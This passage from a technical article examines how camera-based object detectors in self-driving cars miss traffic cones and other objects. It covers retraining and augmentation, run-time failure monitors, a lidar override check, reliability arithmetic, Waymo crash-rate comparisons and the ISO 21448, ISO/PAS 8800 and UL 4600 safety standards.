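| New random images | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images from Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images, with more from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on new, varied images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but did not fix the trouble at the intersection. The last network rarely left the runway there, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline, and it did worse than the other two new networks on the rest of the runway. It still failed in 14 per cent of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

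Fremont and colleagues also further trained the network that had been trained on new random images, using 20 per cent more images. When the extra images were random, the share of successful runs rose from 82 to 85 per cent. When they came from conditions in which the system tended to fail, it stayed at 82 per cent, and when they all showed the intersection, it fell to 73 per cent. The SqueezeDet study lacked this comparison between random and targeted images.

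### A repair for the cones

An engineer who adds only pictures of cones in front of orange cars could make the cone detector worse in a similar way. The network might learn that an orange car means cones, and report them even when the road is clear. The following hypothetical repair uses four car colours and three positions for the cones, and keeps some combinations out of training:

| Car behind the cones | Cones on the left | Cones in the middle | Cones on the right |
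|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | train | hold out | train |
| Yellow | hold out | train | train |
| Silver | train | train | hold out |
| Blue | hold out | train | train |

The engineer adds 800 pictures to the original training images. Of these, 400 show cars with cones, with 50 pictures for each of eight pairings of colour and position. The remaining four pairings do not appear in training, though every colour and every position does. The other 400 pictures show the same cars without cones, 100 in each colour, so that an orange car does not predict cones. Car models, backgrounds and distances vary independently of colour.

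The test set needs the four held-out pairings and some scenes that differ more from the training pictures:

| Test scene | If the network learned to recognise cones | If it memorised orange cars |
|---|---|---|
| Orange car, cones in the middle | finds them | misses them or puts boxes to the left or right |
| Orange car, no cones | reports no cones | reports cones |
| Orange lorry, cones in front | finds them | may miss them |
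| Red car, cones in front | finds them | no better than before |

The other three held-out pairings serve as a control. If the network misses many cones in front of orange cars but few in those three pairings, orange cars are still a specific problem. If it misses many in all four, it has probably memorised pairings in general. With 200 pictures of a pairing, a miss rate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

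The test should record the estimated distance to the cones as well as whether the detector finds them, because in the published account of the crash the car changed lanes too early. The engineer should then test the whole simulated car for failures again, since retraining may have moved the problem to another colour. If the engineer uses the held-out pictures to choose more training data, the next round needs a new test set.

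### Remedies that do not target a known failure

The cone repair works only for a failure that someone has already found. Other remedies try to make a detector less dependent on surroundings in general. Gairola and colleagues compared several by training the detector Co-DINO on COCO and testing it on photographs of objects with typical and atypical companions. The table gives average precision:

| Training method | All photographs | Typical companions | Atypical companions | Gap |
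|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 43.5 | 44.2 | 35.5 | 8.7 |
| Standard flips, crops and resizing | 51.8 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 9.2 |
| Random colour changes | 47.6 | 49.1 | 40.1 | 9.0 |
| Mosaic (several photographs joined into one) | 45.8 | 46.1 | 39.7 | 6.4 |
| Pasted objects | 52.1 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 9.0 |
| Pasted objects, then training with atypical companions | 52.9 | 54.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 |

Random colour changes, or colour jitter, worked better than no augmentation but worse than the standard method, and they left the gap almost unchanged. Colour jitter usually shifts the colours of a whole image, so an orange cone and the orange car behind it change together. Repainting only the car, as is possible in a simulator, would more directly teach the network to ignore the car's colour.

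Mosaic produced the smallest gap between the scores for typical and atypical companions, but only because both scores fell and the typical one fell more. A smaller gap is therefore not an improvement in itself.

The last row uses a method that Gairola and colleagues developed to favour unusual pairings. Ordinary copy-and-paste augmentation chooses objects without regard to what is already in the photograph. Their method takes the largest object $a$ in the photograph and chooses an object of class $j$ to paste with probability

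$$P(j \mid a) \propto \exp\left(3.5 \times \frac{1 - \text{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}\right)$$

An object that often appears with $a$, with an NPMI of 0.5, has a weight of about 2.4. For an object that never appears with $a$ in the training photographs, the researchers set the fraction to 1, which gives a weight of about 33. The method is therefore about 14 times as likely to choose the second object. In the last stage of training, the method also adds a few generated scenes with atypical companions.

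Adding generated scenes to the training data raised the score for atypical companions by 1.5 points and the score for typical ones by 0.8, compared with standard training. This closed less than a tenth of the gap between the two scores. On generated test scenes, the gap fell from 6.3 to 2.1 points, but it may have helped that the extra training scenes came from the same image generator.

Training on images that show objects in new surroundings can also reduce missed detections. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector on COCO plus about 11,000 altered images, in which they had replaced the background or moved, rotated or resized an object. Across the five versions they tried, missed detections on unaltered photographs fell by 8.9 to 21.1 per cent and average precision rose by 1.1 to 2.6 per cent.

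The retrained detectors also returned 22 to 36 per cent more boxes. Unless the original detector missed more than half of all objects, some of the extra boxes must have been wrong, because the newly found objects were too few to account for them. Wrong boxes could make a car brake unnecessarily.

Training can also directly discourage a network from relying on an object's usual companions. One method that Singh and colleagues tested in 2020 penalises the network for using the same part of an image to recognise an object and its companion. Another splits the network's features into an object half and a context half, and lets only the object half learn from images without the companion. When the companion was present, the second method lost less accuracy than the first, and almost none overall. Both methods need a list of companions, so they would help with the cones only if the list included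 what usually stands near them.

Larger and more varied pretraining needs no such list, but it hasn't removed the problem. When Gairola and colleagues trained the heavily pretrained Grounding DINO further with pasted and atypical companions, its overall score rose from 56.9 to 58.9, but the gap fell only from 6.3 to 6.0 points. None of these experiments used traffic cones, and a gain averaged over everyday objects may not carry over to cones.

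### Monitors that predict missed objects

Retraining cannot guarantee that a detector will find every cone, so a car also needs protection while it is driving. A run-time monitor is a second program that checks the detector and raises an alarm when the detector has probably missed something. Many monitors are trained on labelled recordings to recognise which patterns in the detector's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute, accompany misses.

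Earlier monitors predicted a frame's average precision, which can hide a single missed object. *LFA* (2026) instead labels a frame as an error if any true object has no matching box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5. This definition covers every missed cone in the training recordings, but also every missed car in the distance. If a detector has a 95 per cent chance of finding each object, independently of the others, a frame with 20 objects has a 64 per cent chance of containing a miss, so a car that braked for every such frame would brake most of the time in scenes that busy.

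Monitors can concentrate on the objects that matter. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict when a detector will miss people. The monitor also uses a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, whereas earlier monitors used only the detector's own signals. The foundation model could help if the detector's activations give no sign of trouble. However, a monitor for missed people would not be trained to warn about missed cones.

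*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts only misses in the region ahead where they would be dangerous. In its example, a car with a tracker that stores earlier detections approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At 10 frames a second, that would leave 1.4 seconds from the first miss to raise an alarm and brake. If the detector has never found the object, as may happen with cones in front of an orange car, the tracker has no earlier detections to use.

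Using several frames can make the alarm more reliable. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for lidar detectors that uses short statistical summaries of the activations over time. On the driving dataset nuScenes, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise identical single-frame monitor.

An activation monitor would help most with the cones if the network did not detect them at all, as the preprint reports. The monitor would still need training on similar misses, and if its recordings include no cones near orange cars, it may fail in the same cases as the detector. If the network detected the cones but also labelled the orange car as a cone, a monitor trained on *LFA*'s labels would probably not raise an alert, because no object was missed.

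A monitor that checks 10 frames a second and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row before the car stops reduces false stops but delays necessary ones. The car could also slow down after a single alarm and brake fully only if the alarm persists.

### A lidar check that can override the main system

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) added a simple lidar check to Apollo that brakes the car when Apollo misses something in the way. The check uses no training data and does not classify the objects it finds. It follows each vertical line of lidar points outwards from the car and compares the slope between neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope stays near zero, and the check marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

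The program then compares these obstacles with Apollo's list. If an obstacle is not on the list and the car might hit it within the time needed to stop, the car brakes. Because the check uses simple geometry, the researchers could calculate what it is bound to detect under stated conditions, and from that a safe speed:

$$v = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

where $a$ is the car's braking deceleration, $L$ is the computing delay and $D$ is the distance available for stopping. With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, they obtained 17.71 metres per second (64 kilometres an hour) for an obstacle 0.75 metres high. This corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres.

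The researchers tested the system in 2,400 simulated runs towards a stationary vehicle. Below the safe speed, the car did as well with the vehicle deleted from Apollo's list as it did when braking from the start. They also ran the lidar check on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. It found all 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, after the researchers inspected 163 doubtful cases by hand and attributed them to inaccurate labels or to one vehicle split into two boxes.

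Lidar is more likely to miss a cone than a car because a cone is narrower. The simulated lidar took a reading every degree, so an obstacle 21 metres away had to be about 37 centimetres wide to be certain of a hit. Most of a cone is narrower than that, so the calculated safe speed would not apply. Where a cone is 17 centimetres wide, a hit is certain only within about 10 metres, which would lower the safe speed to at most 12 metres per second. Waymo's lidar took readings more than seven times as densely, so a hit on the same part of the cone would be certain out to more than 70 metres. Fog and haze shorten the range of any lidar.

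The colour of the car behind the cones does not affect the slope between lidar points. In the preprint's account of the crash, the check would find the cones missing from the list and stop the car, provided the car was close enough to register them and moving slowly enough to brake in time.

The check would not prevent the early lane change. Bansal and colleagues treat an underestimated distance as safe because it will not make the car brake too late. If the network places the cones at half their true distance, the check counts them as detected and does not intervene. It also cannot correct the steering, because it can only limit the car's speed and brake.

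The check also causes some unnecessary braking. In a run past a vehicle in the next lane, the car slowed noticeably when the check detected the vehicle before Apollo did, but the researchers do not report how often false stops would occur in ordinary traffic. Their guarantee covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that remove false alarms. Because the check does not classify obstacles, it could also brake for a harmless one, such as a large plastic bag. At 10 scans a second, if it wrongly found a dangerous obstacle in one scan out of 100,000, the car would brake for nothing about once every 2.8 hours.

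## What rare failures mean for perception reliability

A retrained detector with a lidar check behind it will still miss some cones. How dangerous that is depends on how often the scene occurs, how long the detector keeps missing the cones, whether anything else notices them and whether they are in the car's way. Multiplying these gives a hazard rate, the expected number of crashes per mile from one cause. All the values in this table are invented:

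| Step | Value | Events left per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| The car passes cones | once every 5 miles | 200,000 |
| An orange car stands behind them | 1 in 20,000 | 10 |
| The detector misses the cones for long enough to matter | 90% | 9 |
| No other sensor or check notices them | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| The cones are in the car's path and it crashes | 1 in 10 | 0.009 |

The result is 9 crashes in a billion miles, or one in about 111 million miles. Without a second sensor, there would be one crash in about 1.1 million miles. Each value in the calculation has to be the one for this scene. If the lidar detects 99 per cent of all missed cones but only half of those in front of orange cars, the fourth step is 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100, and the hazard rate is 50 times higher.

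### Rare groups in an average

Suppose the detector misses the cones in 0.1 per cent of ordinary encounters and in 90 per cent of those with an orange car. If 1 encounter in 20,000 has an orange car, the overall miss rate is

$$0.99995 \times 0.001 + 0.00005 \times 0.9 \approx 0.001045$$

The orange cars therefore raise the rate from 0.100 per cent to about 0.1045 per cent. An engineer would need about 2 million encounters to distinguish a difference that small from chance.

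A test of 5,000 encounters has a 78 per cent chance of containing no orange car, since (1 − 1/20,000)^5,000 is about 0.78. If it does contain one, the detector will probably miss the cones, but the total number of misses won't distinguish that miss from about five ordinary ones.

In this example, orange cars account for only 4 per cent of all missed encounters, but it may still make sense to fix those misses first. If a second sensor catches 999 of every 1,000 ordinary misses but only half of those with an orange car, about 96 per cent of the misses that get past both sensors involve an orange car.

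If an engineer already suspects orange cars, 100 staged encounters with them would produce about 90 misses, which nobody could overlook.

### Repeated frames

A detector processes many images of the same cones as the car approaches. If it misses them in 10 per cent of frames, independently each time, the chance that it misses them in ten given frames in a row is one in ten billion. Random camera noise can cause roughly independent misses. Misses caused by an orange car behind the cones are not independent, because the car stays there in every frame.

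Let $c$ be the share of encounters in which something makes the detector miss every frame, and $p$ the miss rate per frame in the rest. The chance of missing all $n$ frames is

$$P = c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

If $c$ is 1 in 1,000, $p$ is 0.1 and $n$ is 10, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten million times higher than if the frames were independent. But the average miss rate per frame rises only from 10 to 10.09 per cent. A test should therefore record the longest run of misses in each encounter as well as the average.

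Frames that fail together are also weak evidence when they succeed together. If the results of any two frames in an encounter have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ frames are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Five seconds of video at 30 images a second gives 150 frames. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth about 1.1. A test set of a million such frames covers fewer than 7,000 encounters, and the number of encounters is the better guide to its size.

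### A second sensor

The same problem arises with sensors. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same object once in a million times. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, in which a share $\beta$ of each channel's misses comes from a cause that affects both:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)\,p\bigr)^2$$

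With $p$ = 0.001 and $\beta$ = 5 per cent, both channels miss about 51 objects in a million. The shared cause accounts for 50 of those and coincidence for about 1. The table also shows what a third channel would add if the shared cause affected it too.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by both of two channels, per million | Missed by all of three channels, per million |
|---|---|---|
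| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 20% | 201 | 200 |

With shared causes at 5 per cent, a third channel hardly helps, while cutting them to 1 per cent removes about four fifths of the joint misses. Bansal and colleagues point out that running copies of the same system does not protect against a fault in the algorithm they share. A camera and a lidar differ more than two copies do, but fog can affect both, and their networks may have learned from recordings of the same streets. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that a specially shaped object could escape detection by both sensors at once.

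Colour is unlikely to make a camera and a lidar fail together. A lidar measures the distance to a surface by timing a pulse of light there and back. The round trip takes about 100 nanoseconds for a cone 15 metres away and about 133 for a car 20 metres away. Painting the car orange does not change either time, but in the earlier example it reduced the colour difference around the cone in the camera image to an eighth.

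Paint can still affect how much light comes back. For a surface wider than the beam, the strength of the return is proportional to $\rho / R^2$, where $\rho$ is the share of light the surface reflects and $R$ is its distance. The maximum range is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$. If a lidar can detect a surface that reflects 40 per cent of the light up to 100 metres away, it can detect one that reflects 10 per cent only up to 50 metres away.

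Most car lidars use infrared light, at wavelengths such as 905 or 1,550 nanometres, so two paints that look different to a person may reflect the pulse equally well. Black paint is a bigger concern than orange because the carbon in many black pigments absorbs infrared as well as visible light. Cao and colleagues note that lidar captures colour less well than cameras do.

This protects the measurement, but not everything software does with it. A network that groups lidar points into objects could still fail because of context, for example by merging a cone with the car just behind it, whatever colour the car is.

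### The rule of three

Suppose a detector has passed $n$ encounters without missing any cones. Its true miss rate $p$ could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, one looks for the $p$ at which a perfect record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate at about 3/n after n encounters without a miss. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 60,000 such encounters, the bound is 1 in 20,000. In the example, orange cars occur exactly that often, so the perfect record is just compatible with a detector that misses the cones in front of every orange car.

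The rule assumes that the test encounters come from the same distribution as those the car will meet. Suppose all 60,000 took place in a city with hardly any orange cars, and the company then expands to a city with orange taxis, where 1 encounter in 500 has one behind the cones. If the detector misses 90 per cent of those, its miss rate there is at least 0.18 per cent, or 36 times the bound, which is valid only for the first city.

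It also assumes that the detector stays the same. Strictly, each retrained version starts again from zero.

Testing groups separately takes far fewer trials. If the detector finds the cones in all 300 staged encounters with orange cars, its miss rate in that group is at most about 1 per cent. If 1 in 20,000 encounters involves an orange car, orange cars cause a miss in at most about 1 of 2 million encounters. Getting the same bound from randomly chosen encounters would take 6 million successes. This method depends on knowing how common orange cars are, and on the staged scenes being similar enough to real ones.

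### The argument from crash rates

Some safety researchers, including Waymo's, give more weight to results from real driving. Real driving contains rare scenes at their true frequency, including ones nobody thought to test. A crash rate also reflects only the detector errors that the rest of the car did not compensate for.

The best evidence for this position comes from Waymo. Its most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. The paper combines police crash records with hourly traffic data to compare Waymo with people driving in the same places at the same hours.

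The hour matters because human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.7 to 6.2 times the average on weekends. Waymo drives a lot at night. People who drove at Waymo's times and places would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of drivers overall. Compared with them, Waymo's results were:

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
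| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Airbag deployment | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. They show 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58.

Single-vehicle crashes are the most relevant to missed objects, because a crash into a fixed object usually involves only one vehicle. Waymo had 2 with injuries, compared with 72 expected for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end crashes, only 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected. That count includes crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo.

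Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The researchers first removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, which left 736. Because companies have to report much smaller bumps than people usually do, the researchers then judged which of these crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22 per cent met that standard.

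Over about 50 million driverless miles, 64 of Waymo's crashes met the standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there was less data. Its single-vehicle crash rate was 85 per cent lower overall.

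These studies use the average driver as their benchmark, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this benchmark "way too low". A study of insurance claims partly addresses the objection, because it also compares Waymo with people driving recent cars that have modern driver assistance. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than this group over 25.3 million miles. Careful, sober drivers in new cars would be a harder benchmark, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

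Fatal crashes have so far been too rare to compare self-driving fleets directly with human drivers. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show, by the rule of three, that its rate was lower. The actual human rate varies widely by place. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston.

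### The argument from the long tail

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that miles driven are a poor guide to the surprises still to come. How many miles it takes to find them depends on how they are distributed. Consider two invented worlds, in both of which a car meets something it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles:

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
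|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | once in a million miles | once in a billion miles |
| Kinds met in 10 million miles | nearly all | about 1,000 |
| Surprises left after fixing those | almost none | 99% |

If most of the remaining risk comes from a long tail, meaning a very large number of rare conditions, engineers who fix every problem they meet will barely reduce that risk, because each condition contributes so little of it.

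Seshia and two other researchers in formal verification, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, argue that engineers should state exactly what the whole car must do, work out what this requires of the detector, and search for scenes in which the detector fails to meet that requirement. Because nobody can list every feature of a street, they also propose identifying assumptions about the surroundings that are enough to keep the car safe, and having the car monitor them as it drives. For the cones, one assumption might be that the camera's estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle is within 2 metres of the lidar's, which the car could check even if engineers hadn't identified orange as a problem.

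Waymo has a good, direct reply to the long-tail argument. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet situations that one person might see once in a lifetime. If they failed to cope with many of these, their crash rate would be higher. Even though nobody can list the surprises in the table's second world, they can still be counted because they turn up every 10,000 miles. The orange-car hazard from the start of this section would add about 2.4 crashes in 271.3 million miles, which is too few to detect among Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes but also a small part of the harm.

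A structured search has no comparable total, because nobody knows how many failures remain when it stops finding them. *TeraSim* (2025) partly combines the two approaches by simulating ordinary traffic in which dangerous events occur at estimated natural rates. In about 6,000 runs, the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed 0.00416 times per mile, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. However, the researchers gave the module the true positions of all objects, so detector errors caused none of these crashes.

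Crash rates are least reliable as a guide when the software or driving conditions change. Waymo's comparison pools many versions of its software and covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The construction-zone incursions behind Waymo's recalls happened on freeways and caused no reported collisions, so these figures don't include them. A single flaw in shared software can also affect a whole fleet on the same night, whereas human mistakes are spread over many drivers.

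Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before it releases new software, using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It then uses crash data to check that decision, but does not claim that its crash rates show the cars are safe enough. So the company accepts part of Koopman's position in practice, and the dispute is largely about how much outsiders should trust a safety case they cannot fully inspect. For surface streets that Waymo already drives, the crash rates are better evidence than any search could provide, but they provide very little evidence about a new type of road, a new city or a rare group like the orange cars.

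### Triggering conditions in the safety standards

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a programming error. A detector that misses cones in front of an orange car may have neither. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such problems under the name "safety of the intended functionality". In its terms, the detector's poor recognition of cones against similar colours is a functional insufficiency, meaning a weakness in the system, and the orange car is a triggering condition, meaning a circumstance that exposes the weakness.

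The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should find as many unknown hazardous scenarios as possible, then make the known ones safe. They also have to argue that the risk from any they have not found is acceptably low.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to components that use machine learning. Because a network's behaviour comes largely from its training data, the standard requires developers to specify which conditions the data must cover, check it for gaps and trace errors back to their likely causes. For the cone detector, the specification could require cones in front of vehicles of every common colour.

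UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 and drafted under Koopman's lead, asks for a safety case covering the whole vehicle and its operation. It sets no maximum crash rate. The safety case must address long lists of hazards and pitfalls or justify leaving any out, and companies must keep measuring whether their claims hold. If a company claims that its cars detect cones at 50 metres against any background, repeated late detections would show that the claim is false, even if no car has hit anything.

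### The orange car under ISO 21448

A company that followed ISO 21448 would handle the orange car roughly as follows. The crash figures continue the invented example.

1. Describe the function. The car changes lanes when its camera network places cones less than 15 metres ahead.
2. Identify the hazard. A late lane change could make the car hit the obstruction, possibly with people inside or next to it.
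3. Set an acceptance criterion, such as at most one crash of this kind in a billion miles.
4. Look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. A simulated search finds the orange car, and a recolouring test confirms that the colour matters.
5. Estimate the risk. At 9 crashes in a billion miles, it exceeds the criterion.
6. Change the system. The company could retrain the detector, add a lidar check, redesign the controller or keep the car away from roadworks.
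7. Test the known scenario again. If the new detector finds the cones in 300 staged encounters, the bound of 1 per cent brings the estimate down to at most 0.1 crashes in a billion miles.
8. Look for scenarios nobody has thought of, by driving and by random simulation.
9. Monitor the cars after release and repeat the process when something new appears.

The seventh step relies on the lidar still missing only 1 in 100 of these cones. The eighth step is the hardest because the company would have to drive 3 billion miles without a crash to demonstrate a rate of one crash per billion miles by driving alone. It therefore has to combine road tests, simulation and argument.

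The two accounts of the cone crash would need separate entries. If the network mistakes the orange car for a cone, the triggering condition is the same, but the hazard is a lane change that starts too early.

### Current regulation

None of these standards is a law. In the United States, companies must report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, but they do not have to report miles. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS considers the reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of automated driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which does not require mileage. This comparison covers every company that reports, but it does not measure how often their cars crash.

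Crash counts are easy to misread without the number of miles driven. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November. That may only mean that Waymo's vehicles do most of the autonomous driving in the state.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, rather than a crash rate, when it banned driverless Waymos from freeways. It called the freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has taken effective action, but the cars may still carry passengers on surface streets.
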